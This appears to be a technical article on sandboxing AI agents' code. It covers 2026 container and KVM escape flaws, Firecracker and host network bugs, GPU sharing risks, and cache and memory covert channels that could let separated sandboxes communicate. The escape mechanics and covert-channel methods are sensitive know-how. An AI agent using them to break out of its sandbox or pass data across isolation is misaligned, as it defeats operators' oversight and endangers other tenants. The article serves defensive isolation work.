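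The rule does not cover the RxRPC half of Dirty Frag, which works without a new namespace, according to the University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300*. Docker's profile does not block RxRPC sockets, but it does block the kernel's key store, which RxRPC uses for its encryption keys, so a default container may still be safe. Canonical warned that Dirty Frag might allow container escapes, but knew of no published exploit that did so.

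Copy Fail needed no capability. Containers share the host's page cache, so a write from one container could alter files in use by the host and other containers, including shared parts of container images (Docker, 2026). The strict Restricted security standard in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, did not block the attack, according to Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*. A working exploit was public before many distributions had a patched kernel.

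In version 29.4.2, Docker's engineers tried to block AF_ALG sockets with seccomp. A seccomp filter can refuse AF_ALG in the normal `socket` call, where it appears as a plain number among the arguments. But the older `socketcall` passes that number behind a pointer, which seccomp cannot follow. Docker therefore blocked `socketcall` completely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 allowed the call again and moved the check to AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security modules that can refuse a socket when the kernel creates it. On a host with neither module active, a program can still open an AF_ALG socket through `socketcall`. Docker's reference page still lists `socketcall` as blocked, so operators should check the profile they run.

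Some kernel flaws can be reached through system calls that no filter can sensibly block. gVisor's developers list one such flaw, GhostLock, a 2026 use-after-free in `futex`, which threads in almost every multithreaded program use to wait for and wake each other. Operators of ordinary containers have no practical option except to patch the kernel.

Other settings limit what an attacker gains. Anthropic recommends starting agent containers with the `no-new-privileges` option, which stops programs from gaining privileges through setuid files. This would block the usual way of turning Copy Fail into root access, but not the write to the page cache. Rootless containers, whose root user is an ordinary user on the host, have a similar effect. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes running the exploit in a rootless container made with Podman, an alternative to Docker, where the kernel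 blocked the privilege escalation. Mounting files read-only doesn't help, because the flaw bypasses the permission check.

Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* reports a test of the Fragnesia exploit on OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes product, using a vulnerable kernel. The exploit failed in a standard container because it could not create a user namespace, and it failed again when the container ran as root. With privileged settings and no seccomp filter, it created the namespace, but SELinux refused the user mapping that would have given it capabilities there. The tester, who works in technical marketing at Red Hat, tried only one exploit on one cluster. Root in a privileged container may already hold the network capabilities that the exploit was trying to obtain, so an attacker who adapted it might not need a namespace. The result for the standard container is more convincing because it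 agrees with what the flaw requires.

### Why 5,976 CVEs do not mean 5,976 ways out

Security databases give each published flaw a CVE number. Cybernews cites a count of 5,976 Linux kernel CVEs from January to late September 2026, more than 20 a day. The count comes from depthfirst, which sells AI security tools.

The kernel project assigns a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, because its developers often can't tell at the time whether an attacker could exploit the bug. For example, GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists CVE-2025-71085, in which code that labels IPv6 packets requests an impossibly large buffer and crashes the kernel. A crash can stop a host but doesn't give an attacker control of it. Many other CVEs are in drivers for hardware that a cloud server doesn't have.

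The count also misses some serious flaws. gVisor's developers keep a list of high-impact flaws relevant to Kubernetes, and one of its 2026 entries, a container escape through Linux's code for combining network cards, has no CVE number. Severity ratings don't reliably identify the serious flaws either. Red Hat rated the nf_tables flaw "moderate", but it led to a public root exploit. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72018 kernel* (2026) rates the SMC-D flaw medium, while OSV rates it high, at 7.8 out of 10.

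A kernel flaw matters most to an operator when it has a working exploit and the sandbox's settings leave the faulty code within reach. Gridinsoft's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* reports that on 27 August the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw, an out-of-bounds write in the kernel's IPv6 code, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. It matters more to someone running containers than the thousands of kernel fixes for crashes.

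### Are containers still a security boundary?

depthfirst says they no longer are, because AI tools find kernel flaws faster than distributions ship fixes. In September it reported that a container escape it had disclosed in August was still unpatched in the latest Ubuntu release. Edera's *Containers Don't Contain* goes further and argues that they never were, since the kernel has no concept of a container, only namespaces and cgroups that assume the process inside isn't hostile. Both companies benefit if customers believe this. But the security blogger raesene (2026), in *Do Containers Still Contain?*, reaches nearly the same conclusion without promoting a product. He advises that if an attacker might run code in a container, its owner should assume the attacker can get out.

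The claim does not hold for all of the 2026 flaws. Default settings prevent a container from reaching the nf_tables flaw, the SMC-D flaw, Fragnesia and half of Dirty Frag, and a hardened container exposes even less.

Unreviewed agent code, however, can escape its container through a single reachable flaw, and Copy Fail was reachable from default containers for years before Docker changed its settings. Block lists mostly cover known flaws. Docker blocked io_uring after flaws in it made breakouts possible, and AF_ALG after Copy Fail. A container should not be the only barrier around an agent on a host that holds other customers' data or valuable credentials. Relying on a container alone is more reasonable on a machine that does one job and holds nothing else worth stealing.

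gVisor does much better against these particular flaws. Its developers counted 24 of the 25 entries for 2026 as defended by early August, including Fragnesia and GhostLock. The other was a flaw in shared graphics processors, which has since been patched. Because the Sentry answers the script's requests itself, they never arrive at the host's AF_ALG or ESP code. Even for GhostLock, where the Sentry does call the host's `futex`, the confined program doesn't compose that call. The developers keep this record themselves and chose what to list, so it's no estimate of how gVisor would fare against all kernel flaws. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* objects that a flaw behind one of the Sentry's own host calls could still let an attacker through, though the attacker would usually have to take over the Sentry first.

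### The same flaw inside a microVM

An agent that exploits Copy Fail in a microVM alters only the guest kernel's page cache, which the second-stage page table keeps separate from the host's memory. The agent can take over the guest's kernel, but the host's files and the other guests stay unchanged. CERT/CC states that Copy Fail cannot be used directly to escape from a guest to its host.

The gain is smaller when many workloads share one guest. Cloud companies commonly run Kubernetes inside virtual machines, and gVisor's developers label most of the flaws on their list "pod-to-guest" (a pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together). An attacker who escapes a container in this setup controls the virtual machine and every other container in it. The hardware boundary protects the cloud company's host but does little to protect a customer whose agents all run in that machine. Giving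 each job its own microVM avoids this.

Attackers who control the guest's kernel can also use it to attack the host. An ordinary program in the guest can reach the virtual disk only through the guest's driver, which sends well-formed requests. With control of the kernel, attackers can send malformed requests straight to the VMM's emulated devices and try flaws they couldn't reach before, such as Januscape, a 2026 use-after-free in KVM that allows a guest-to-host escape. If the agent already has root in the guest, as it does in Docker's sandbox, attackers usually don't need to exploit the guest's kernel first, because root can normally load code into it.

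## How can code in a virtual machine still attack the host?

Attackers who control a guest's kernel have four routes to the host. They can attack the hypervisor, which on Linux is KVM, a part of the host's kernel. They can attack the VMM through the devices it emulates. They can attack other parts of the host's kernel by sending traffic, mainly network packets, that those parts have to process. If the guest has been given a physical device, usually a graphics processor (GPU), they can attack the device or the software that manages access to it.

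A flaw in KVM or in the host's network code can let attackers run code in the host's kernel, which enforces every other restriction on the machine. If the flaw is in an emulated device, they gain control of the VMM, an ordinary program that operators can confine further with a tool such as Firecracker's jailer.

### Shadow page tables

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) is a use-after-free in KVM code that most virtual machines never run. The code supports x86 processors without second-stage page tables.

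A processor that can follow only one page table at a time can't use the guest's own table, because the entries there hold guest page numbers rather than the real pages where the host keeps the data. The hypervisor therefore builds a shadow page table that maps the guest's virtual pages directly to real pages. If the guest's table maps virtual page 10 to guest page 50, and the host keeps guest page 50 in real page 900, the shadow table maps virtual page 10 to real page 900. The processor follows the shadow table, which the guest cannot write to. Whenever the guest changes an entry in its own table, the hypervisor has to update the shadow table to match.

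Processors with EPT or NPT do both lookups themselves, so KVM normally doesn't need shadow tables. It does need them for nested virtualisation, where a guest (the outer guest) runs its own virtual machine (the nested guest) and the outer guest's kernel writes a second-stage table for it. A memory access in the nested guest needs three translations: from the nested guest's virtual address to its physical address, from there to the outer guest's physical address, and from there to the host's memory. The processor can do only two, so KVM combines the last two into a shadow table, which the processor uses as its second-stage table.

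A hostile outer guest writes one of the two tables that KVM has to combine, so it controls the input to the old code. Root.cz's *Januscape* notes that EPT or NPT support in the processor doesn't protect against this. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he thinks the flaw survived so long because nesting is optional and few people reviewed code that standard deployments don't use.

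### The comparison missing in Januscape

KVM sometimes has to take memory away from a guest, for example when the VMM removes a block of it. KVM must then delete every shadow entry that leads to that memory. It finds these entries with a reverse map, which lists the shadow entries for each guest page.

KVM keeps a record for each group of 512 shadow entries and uses it to work out which guest page an entry stands for. If the guest mapped one large 2 MB page, KVM splits it into 512 consecutive 4 KB pages, stores only the first page's number, and adds the entry's position to get the others. It marks such a group as "direct" in a field of the record called the role. If the guest mapped 4 KB pages individually, they can be anywhere in its memory, so KVM has to store all their numbers.

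When a guest replaces a large page with a table of small ones, KVM should start a new group, because the old record no longer describes the entries correctly. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026), which reproduces the kernel developers' description, the function that looks for a group to reuse did not compare roles. So if the page number matched, KVM put entries for individually mapped pages into a group marked as direct.

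In an example with invented numbers, a direct group starts at guest page 1,024, so KVM calculates that the entry at position 5 stands for page 1,029. After the guest's change, the entry actually stands for page 7,000, and KVM correctly lists it under 7,000 in the reverse map. When KVM later deletes the entry, it looks under the calculated number, 1,029, and leaves the listing under 7,000 in place. KVM eventually frees the memory that held the group. The next time the kernel goes through the listings for page 7,000, it follows an address into freed memory.

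The fix makes KVM compare the role as well as the page number before it reuses a group. KVM's developers had already fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2026-46113. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-46113*, that flaw also began with a large page whose mapping changed between two runs of the guest, and KVM then calculated the wrong page numbers. The earlier fix covered groups whose page number no longer matched, but missed those where only the role differed.

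Amazon engineers found another use-after-free in the shadow code by fuzzing, and their report appeared on a public mailing list in March 2026. In *Re*, a reply on that list, Obenour (2026) quotes the report's warning that any x86 guest with nested virtualisation could exploit the bug. Obenour also asks whether Amazon found it while preparing to offer nested virtualisation to its own customers.

Root.cz traces Januscape to a change made in August 2010, for Linux 2.6.36, and dates the fix to 19 June 2026. Root.cz and OSV differ on one repaired version, which is 5.15.211 according to Root.cz and 5.15.222 according to OSV, so operators on the 5.15 series should treat 5.15.222 as the safe one.

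### How strong is the evidence for a full escape?

The public proof-of-concept exploit for the Januscape flaw crashes the host. Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered both Januscape and Dirty Frag, says he has a second exploit that runs code on the host. He had not released it when Root.cz reported on Januscape, so outsiders could confirm only the crash.

The stronger claim has some independent support. Google's kvmCTF programme awarded Kim $250,000 for Januscape, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*. The programme pays that amount for a full escape, so Google's reviewers presumably saw the exploit work.

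Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* scores the flaw 7.8 out of 10, and the kernel's own CVE record scores it 8.8. The scores differ only because Red Hat considers the attack hard to carry out and the kernel's developers consider it easy. Both agree that a successful attack would let the attacker read and alter the host's data.

To use Kim's exploit, an attacker needs root in the guest and a host that offers nested virtualisation. The faulty code runs inside KVM, so the exploit doesn't involve the VMM. Neither replacing QEMU with Firecracker nor Firecracker's seccomp filter would stop it if the guest could still use nesting. The microVM product arrakis offers nesting by default, so an agent with root in an arrakis guest on an unpatched host would have met both conditions.

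### Other flaws in KVM

Kim also disclosed Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), another error in the shadow code. KVM sometimes discards old shadow tables to make room for new ones. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-64561* (2026), KVM checked that a guest's top-level table was still valid before making room. Making room could invalidate that same table, but KVM would still add a mapping to it. The fix makes KVM check the table after making room.

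The Hacker News (2026) reports that Kim's Zapscape exploit runs commands on the host as root. Kim published this exploit. However, a commenter on Red Hat's bug tracker notes that the demonstration ran on a processor emulated in software, and that Kim does not describe it as ready for use against a cloud. An attacker would have to adapt it to real hardware, where timing and memory layout differ.

ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) affects only hosts with arm64 processors. On these machines, KVM emulates a part of the interrupt controller that works out which virtual processor should receive a device's signal. KVM caches the results, and several processors can clear the cache at the same time. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47753 · Linux · Linux Kernel* (2026) explains that after removing an entry, the code dropped a reference to the item it had been looking at instead of the item that the removal returned.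 If another processor had removed the entry first, both dropped the same reference, and the kernel could free a record still in use. VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* says a customer with root in a guest could use the flaw to run code as root on the host.

ITScape does not depend on nesting, so turning nesting off does not prevent it. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-72288* (2026) recorded another race condition in the arm64 interrupt code, which Kim had also reported.

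The fourth flaw, CVE-2026-99312, became public in November 2026 and affects AMD hosts. The hardware finds the second-stage page table through a pointer kept for each virtual processor. KVM changes this pointer when the outer guest starts a nested guest, and restores it afterwards. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), KVM failed to restore the pointer when a reset signal (INIT) stopped the nested guest. The pointer then led to a page that the kernel had freed. Once the kernel reused that page for something the guest could write to, the guest could supply its own second-stage table.

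The processor followed second-stage page-table entries that the guest had written, and these could point to any page of the host's memory. This defeated the main protection that hardware virtualisation offers. The fix makes KVM reset the pointer and related settings at every INIT.

Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found the flaw and tested it on DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, from a virtual machine his team had rented. DigitalOcean says the virtual machine first read the version text of the host's kernel and then about 127 GB of the host's memory, but could not change that memory. The researchers tested writing only on their own AMD server, which had no other customers. There, the virtual machine changed 32 chosen bytes of the host kernel's memory. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* combines the two tests in its account, wrongly suggesting that the researchers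 altered a cloud provider's kernel.

The error came from an incomplete 2022 fix for another flaw in nested virtualisation. In a preliminary assessment, Red Hat gave the new flaw a severity score of 5.6 and expected it to cause only crashes, even though the researchers had already used it to read a cloud host's memory. TecAdmin later listed Red Hat's score as 7.8. The Hacker News reported no known use of this flaw outside research, but also reported that nobody had published a way to detect past attempts.

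All four attacks in the table start with root in the guest.

| Flaw | Affected hosts | Needs nested virtualisation | Effect on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 | Intel and AMD | Yes | Crash, shown publicly; running code, in an unreleased exploit |
| Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561 | x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes | Commands run as root, shown on an emulated processor |
| ITScape, CVE-2026-46316 | arm64 | No | Code run as root, according to VirtFusion |
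| CVE-2026-99312 | AMD | Yes | 127 GB of memory read on a cloud host; 32 bytes written on the researchers' own server |

### Emulated devices

A guest and an emulated virtio device exchange requests through queues in the guest's memory. Before activating the device, the guest's driver writes each queue's size and location into configuration registers, and the device's code relies on those values from then on.

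In Firecracker's PCI support, a guest could still change device registers after activation. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) says a root user in the guest could use this to cause an out-of-bounds write and crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host. Firecracker is written in Rust, but this did not prevent the error, probably because Firecracker needs raw access to the guest's memory, which Rust's automatic checks do not cover. Anthropic reported the flaw to AWS.

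Crashing a Firecracker process is much less serious than a crash caused by Januscape, because it stops only the microVM the attacker already controls, not the other guests on the host.

To run code on the host, an attacker needs more than root access in the guest. AWS gives a custom guest kernel and certain snapshot settings as examples of the extra conditions. (A snapshot is a saved copy of a running microVM, used to start a new one quickly.) An attacker who met these conditions would control the Firecracker process, but would still have to get past the jailer's restrictions if the operator uses it. In an installation like e2b's, where Firecracker runs as root, only the seccomp filter would keep the attacker from using most of root's powers.

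Firecracker leaves PCI off by default and uses MMIO, an older, simpler interface that does not have the flaw. Operators turn PCI on for faster disks and networking, and AWS warns that going back to MMIO may slow both. They can instead keep PCI on and install version 1.14.4 or 1.15.1. AWS says the flaw did not affect any of its services.

### PwnEscape

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) is a flaw in the host kernel's ordinary network code. This code handles a guest's packets after Firecracker passes them to a TAP device, a network interface that exists only in software.

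The flaw concerns checksums, which are numbers calculated from a packet's contents that the receiver uses to detect damage. To save work, Linux lets a guest send a packet with its checksum unfinished. The guest attaches a note specifying which data to include and where in the packet to put the result, so the host's kernel can finish the calculation later.

When the packet arrives, the kernel reads its IPv4 header, the block at the front that holds the addresses. One field gives the header's length, usually 20 bytes, which the kernel checks and then uses to process the packet. If the kernel later has to divide the packet into fragments, it finishes the checksum first. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains that the kernel did not check the guest's note carefully enough, so the checksum could overwrite the length field and change it from 20 to 60.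 The kernel did not check the length again.

In the demonstration, the packet was 28 bytes long, but the kernel copied 60 bytes as the header, so 32 of them came from neighbouring memory on the host. The kernel sent those bytes out in the packet, where the attacker could read them. This is a "time of check to time of use" error, in which a program checks a value, something changes the value, and the program relies on the old check.

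The fix checks that the checksum calculation starts after the header and discards packets that break this rule. According to Desde Linux's *PwnEscape*, it adds the check at five places in the network code. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* reports that Michael S. Tsirkin, the developer responsible for the fix, calls it an additional safeguard and plans a fuller check of the guest's notes as packets arrive. The notes can therefore still be wrong in other ways. Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai, who found the flaw, believes it belongs to a new class of attacks on Linux networking. The plan for a fuller check makes his prediction more plausible.

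Gerke traces the error to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008. Unlike Januscape, which was in a rarely used feature, this bug was in network code that busy hosts had run constantly for 18 years. That weakens the hope that frequent use exposes such bugs. Ordinary traffic would not have triggered the fault because it does not contain checksum notes that point into the header.

### What PwnEscape's discoverers showed, and where

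Yibelo found the flaw, with help from an AI model, during a contest run by the cloud company Vercel. Vercel (2026) invited researchers to break out of Vercel Sandbox, its product for running agents' code, between 18 August and 1 September 2026. It offered up to $50,000 per report from a pool of $1 million and would pay only for an attack that worked on a live sandbox.

The code in a Vercel sandbox runs in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. Vercel counts only the microVM as a security boundary and assumes that hostile code already has full control of the guest's kernel. Escaping the container earned nothing in the contest. The contest also covered the firewall that Vercel runs on the host.

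Yibelo showed a leak of host memory on Vercel's production hosts. Gerke, citing Vercel, puts it at about 32 bytes per packet. An attacker could repeat the leak but could not freely choose which memory lay next to the packet. Vercel has confirmed this result, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*.

The researchers gained root only on their own laboratory machines. They first reported controlled 64-byte writes to the host kernel's memory, without explaining how they got from those writes to control of the host. Their tests also crashed a server along with the virtual machines on it.

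A later demonstration gained root on the host from inside a Firecracker guest. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* notes that Yibelo ran Firecracker 1.16.1 as root and without the jailer, which is not how Firecracker's developers intend operators to run it. The attack gained root because it took over the Firecracker process, which already had root.

iTnews says the jailer limits what an attacker can do after taking over Firecracker. That is true of an attack that stops there. But Yibelo's attack could also read and write the host kernel's memory, and the same kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions. An attacker with that ability might be able to remove them. Nobody has publicly shown this on a properly jailed Firecracker, so the demonstration doesn't settle whether the jailer would have held.

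AWS stated that the flaw did not affect its own EC2, Lambda and Fargate services. According to iTnews, AWS told customers in a 15 October bulletin that "there is no action required". Vercel Sandbox was still exposed, although it runs on EC2, because Vercel rents whole physical servers there and runs Firecracker on them itself, which made the host kernel Vercel's responsibility. An operator that does the same cannot rely on AWS's statement and has to update its own hosts, because software inside the guest can't fix the flaw.

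Early reports wrongly placed the flaw in KVM. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced "a KVM zero day", and Cybernews repeated this before the technical details came out. An operator who responded by turning off nested virtualisation or waiting for a KVM fix would have remained exposed. Other hypervisors may also be at risk if they pass their guests' packets to the same Linux code.

Vercel's bounty payment does not prove that anyone gained root on a production host, though the early reports also suggested a complete takeover of its hosts. Cybernews described the bounty notice as covering an escape to the host and the ability to read, change and run code in other customers' sandboxes. But Vercel's rules paid the top reward of $50,000 for the ability to read *or* modify another customer's data, and a large enough leak of host memory could meet that standard.

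Clubic says an attacker needs high privileges in the guest, while Cybernews says the attacker needs none. The official scores also differ. The kernel's CVE team gives 9.3, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE give 8.8 because they assume the attacker has some privileges. The disagreement matters little for agents that already have root in their guest. None of these sources reports an attack outside research.

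### Physical devices and GPUs

An operator can avoid emulating a device by assigning a real one to the guest, which is called passthrough. Agents that train or run models may need a GPU assigned this way. The guest's driver then controls real hardware that can read and write memory without going through the processor. A unit called the IOMMU limits which memory the device can reach, using tables that the host's kernel writes. The operator depends on those tables and the device's firmware for isolation. The operator also has to clear the device's memory before the next guest uses it.

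Operators more often share a GPU among containers, and the best-known recent flaw, CVE-2025-23266, affected that setup. It was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which makes a host's GPU available inside containers. While a container starts, the toolkit runs small helper programs, called hooks, with high privileges on the host. One of these hooks accepted environment variables from the container's image. Such variables can change how a program loads its code, so whoever wrote the image could run their own code on the host as root. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in July 2025.

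CVE-2025-23266 allows an escape from a container but does not demonstrate one from a virtual machine. If an operator assigns a GPU to a microVM and uses the NVIDIA Container Toolkit there, the vulnerable hook runs inside the guest, so exploiting it gives an attacker root only in the guest. Sharing one GPU driver among several sandboxes removes much of that separation. The one listed 2026 flaw that gVisor did not block involved shared GPUs.

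### Which settings leave the flaws within reach?

Januscape, Zapscape and CVE-2026-99312 all need nested virtualisation, so turning it off blocks all three. Red Hat recommends this for Januscape and explains how to disable nesting in KVM's Intel and AMD modules. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 already had nesting off by default. The Hacker News reports that many cloud providers were not exposed to CVE-2026-99312 because they had never enabled nesting on their AMD hosts. An agent that writes and tests ordinary programs doesn't need to run virtual machines inside its own, although one that tests phone emulators or other sandboxes may.

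A microVM can have few devices and still allow nesting, as arrakis shows. The host's kernel and the VMM both affect what the guest can use. Operators can read the host's current setting from a file Linux provides for each KVM module, but they should also try to open `/dev/kvm` inside a guest, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov did.

CVE-2026-5747 doesn't affect Firecracker under its default settings, because the flaw requires PCI to be turned on. A microVM with no GPU also avoids the risks of GPU passthrough. But operators commonly turn on PCI for faster networking or add a GPU, and each change exposes the host to the corresponding risk.

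No comparable default blocks ITScape on an arm64 host, or PwnEscape on any host that passes guests' packets to the faulty code. An operator can leave out the virtual network card if the agent's model runs elsewhere and the sandbox only has to run code on files already inside it. An agent that downloads packages or calls outside services needs a connection, so the host must process data the guest writes.

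Denying the agent root in its guest would make most of these attacks harder, since the attacker would first have to exploit the guest's kernel. But operators who treat the guest as disposable may be slow to patch that kernel, and an agent that starts without root can then gain it through an unpatched flaw.

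## How can a processor leak data between programs that software keeps apart?

The flaws in KVM, Firecracker and Linux's network code were programming errors, and developers fixed them by adding or correcting a check. A processor can leak data even when the software running on it has no such error.

Programmers rely on a processor's architecture, the published rules for what each instruction does to memory and to registers (the processor's small stores for values in use). The microarchitecture, the machinery that carries out those rules, keeps extra state for speed, such as copies of recent data and records of past decisions. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* that programs can observe this state only indirectly, for instance by timing their own work. Page tables divide memory between programs but do not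 divide this state.

### What programs on one machine share

A server's processor has several cores, each of which can run a program independently. Two programs share more hardware if they run on the same core, but they share some even on different cores. The table follows the typical Intel design that Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Spectre Attacks*, with other components added.

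| Component | What it does | Programs that share it |
|---|---|---|
| First- and second-level caches (L1, L2) | Keep recently used data close to a core | Those on the same core |
| Branch predictors | Guess which instructions a program will run next | Those on the same core |
| Internal buffers | Hold data on its way to or from memory | Those on the same core |
| Execution units | Do arithmetic and other operations | Those running on the same core at the same moment |
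| Last-level cache (L3) | Keeps data for all cores | Those on the same processor |
| Interconnect | Carries data between cores and the last-level cache | Those on the same processor |
| Memory chips | Store the contents of main memory | All those on the machine |

Simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which Intel calls Hyper-Threading, lets one core run two threads at the same time, so that one can use execution units the other leaves idle. An operating system treats the two threads as separate processors and may assign them to different sandboxes.

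Turning SMT off can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, according to Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*. Even with SMT off, sandboxes on a busy host take turns on the same core many times a second, and the caches and predictors may still be in the state the previous sandbox left them in. Weissman and colleagues note that some attacks work just as well when the attacker's program runs just before or after the victim's.

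### How timing reveals a memory access

A processor's clock ticks about three billion times a second, and programs can measure short delays by counting these ticks, called cycles. In an example from *Flush Reload*, a programmer's blog post, reading a variable took 288 cycles from main memory (a cache miss) and 152 from the cache (a cache hit). Both figures include the time taken by the measurement itself, and they vary between machines. The gap of 136 cycles, about 45 billionths of a second, is large enough that a program could treat any read under, say, 220 cycles as a hit.

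In a cache attack, as *PhotoFinish* (2026) describes it, the attacker puts the cache into a known state, lets the victim run, and then measures which data is fast to read. In Flush+Reload, the attacker and the victim share a page of memory, such as part of a program file that both have loaded. The attacker removes a block of that page from the cache. The block is called a cache line and is usually 64 bytes long. If it is fast to read later, the victim must have used it in the meantime.

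Knowing which cache line a program used can reveal a secret. GnuPG, an encryption program, once performed an extra multiplication for every 1 in its secret key and skipped it for every 0, so someone who could tell when the multiplication code ran could read the key. In *Flush+reload*, Yarom and Falkner (2014) recovered on average 96.7% of a key's bits by watching a single signature or decryption. They tested the attack between ordinary programs and between separate virtual machines. The attack used the last-level cache, so the two programs did not have to run on the same core.

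Flush+Reload needs memory that the attacker and victim share. Containers and gVisor sandboxes can share cached host files, and some hosts merge identical pages from different guests to save memory. Without shared memory, an attacker can use Prime+Probe. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and then checks which of that data has become slow to read. Slow reads show where the victim's accesses pushed the attacker's data out of the cache.

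### Turning noisy measurements into a bit

Interrupts and other programs disturb the timings, so a single measurement can be wrong. Suppose it is wrong one time in five, and the errors are independent. If an attacker takes five measurements and uses the majority result, that result is wrong 5.8% of the time. With 15 measurements, the error rate falls to 0.4%.

Averaging also lets an attacker detect very small timing differences. The Flush+Flush attack measures how long a processor takes to remove data from its cache, which depends on whether the data was there. *Flush+Flush* (2015) reported a difference of only 9 to 12 cycles on the three generations of Intel processors it tested. If individual timings typically varied by 50 cycles, the average of 100 of them would vary by about 5, since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements.

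An attacker can repeat a measurement only if the victim repeats the operation on the same secret. Yarom and Falkner barely needed repetition because their method, Flush+Reload, makes few errors. *Automated Detection, Exploitation, and Elimination of Double-Fetch Bugs using Modern CPU Features* (2017) cites accuracies above 99% for it.

### Side channels and covert channels

The attack on GnuPG used a side channel, in which the victim program leaks information unintentionally. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to send information through a route not intended for communication. The sender might load a certain piece of data to signal a 1 and leave it alone to signal a 0, while the receiver times its own reads.

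Covert channels are easier to build than side channels because the attacker writes both the sending and receiving programs. A side channel only works if the victim's behaviour depends on the secret, which developers of encryption software now try to prevent. Their precautions don't stop a covert channel, because its sender leaks data on purpose.

Covert channels matter when an operator separates two agents to stop them from communicating. For example, one agent might read confidential records but have no network access, while another on the same host browses the web. If an attacker's code runs in both sandboxes, the code in the first can signal the records to the code in the second, which can send them out. Both programs must use the same signaling method, which is easy to arrange if one person wrote both. Amazon required the isolation system that became Firecracker to prevent covert channels,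 among other risks.

### How much can a covert channel carry?

Speed alone is a poor measure of a covert channel, because faster signalling usually causes more errors. Researchers instead calculate the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it could carry information reliably with ideal error correction:

C = r(1 − H(p))

Here *r* is the number of bits sent per second and *p* is the probability that a bit arrives flipped. *H(p)* is the binary entropy, the share of each bit's information that the errors destroy:

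H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With no errors, *H* is 0 and the capacity equals the raw rate. If half the bits are wrong, *H* is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the received bits are no more accurate than random guesses.

*DRAMA* (2015) describes how two virtual machines on different cores of a desktop computer can communicate through its memory chips. These chips store data in rows and keep the most recently used row in each section ready for reading, so switching to another row takes longer. A sender can therefore signal a receiver by using a different row in the same section, which slows the receiver's reads even if the two share no data.

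The channel sent 411,000 bits a second, with 4.1% of them wrong. *H*(0.041) is about 0.247, so the capacity was 411,000 × (1 − 0.247), or about 309,000 bits a second. At this capacity, a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a thousandth of a second to send, and a one-megabyte document would take about 26 seconds.

The researchers had configured the virtual machines with very large memory pages, which make it easier for a program to work out where its data is in the memory chips. On a server, they also sent 596,000 bits a second between virtual machines on two separate processors, with an error rate of 0.4%. Giving each sandbox its own processor therefore doesn't close this channel if the processors share memory.

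Other shared components can carry data faster. *Lord of the Ring(s)* (2021) measured a capacity of 3.35 million bits a second between two cores for a channel through the interconnect, which doesn't require the sender and receiver to share a cache. A sender can also choose from more than two signals, so that each can carry more than one bit. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) measured 4.0 bits per signal for a channel with 257 possible signals, half the theoretical maximum.

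Operators should not rank components by such figures. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, reviewed 83 attack papers and found an average of 5.72 evaluation flaws per paper. Papers also define the error rate differently. Some count only flipped bits, as in the formula, while others also count bits lost or added in transit. Results from a quiet laboratory machine may not hold in a busy cloud, though Fayolle and colleagues cite one channel designed for clouds that carried tens of kilobytes a second with no observed errors in a realistic setting.

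### What transient execution leaves behind

The channels described so far reveal which data a program used or carry data that a sender chose to send. Transient execution attacks can reveal the contents of memory that the attacker has no permission to read.

A value that isn't in the cache can take several hundred cycles to arrive. A modern processor works ahead on later instructions while it waits, and sometimes it has to guess which instructions those are. If it guesses wrong, or if an earlier instruction turns out to be forbidden, it discards the results of the later instructions, which are then called transient.

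Canella and colleagues divide the attacks into five phases:

1. The attacker prepares the caches or predictors.
2. The processor starts an instruction that it will later have to abandon or whose outcome it has guessed wrongly.
3. Before it notices, it runs transient instructions that read a secret and use it to decide which memory location to load next.
4. It notices the problem and discards the results, but the loaded data stays in the cache.
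5. The attacker times the possible locations, and the fast one reveals the secret.

Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, show the last steps with a harmless example. They set aside 256 pages of memory, one for each possible value of a byte. A transient instruction used the value 84 to choose a page. The processor discarded the instruction, but when the researchers timed access to each page, only page 84 was fast. In the attack, transient instructions send data through the cache, which serves as a covert channel.

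### Spectre

In a Spectre attack, the attacker trains the processor to make a wrong prediction. Kocher and colleagues give the example of a program that receives a position in a list and checks that it is inside the list before reading the entry. After many valid requests, the branch predictor will predict that the check succeeds. The attacker then asks for a position far outside the list. While the processor is still waiting for the list's length, it reads whatever is stored at that position, and a later transient instruction leaves a trace of it in the cache.

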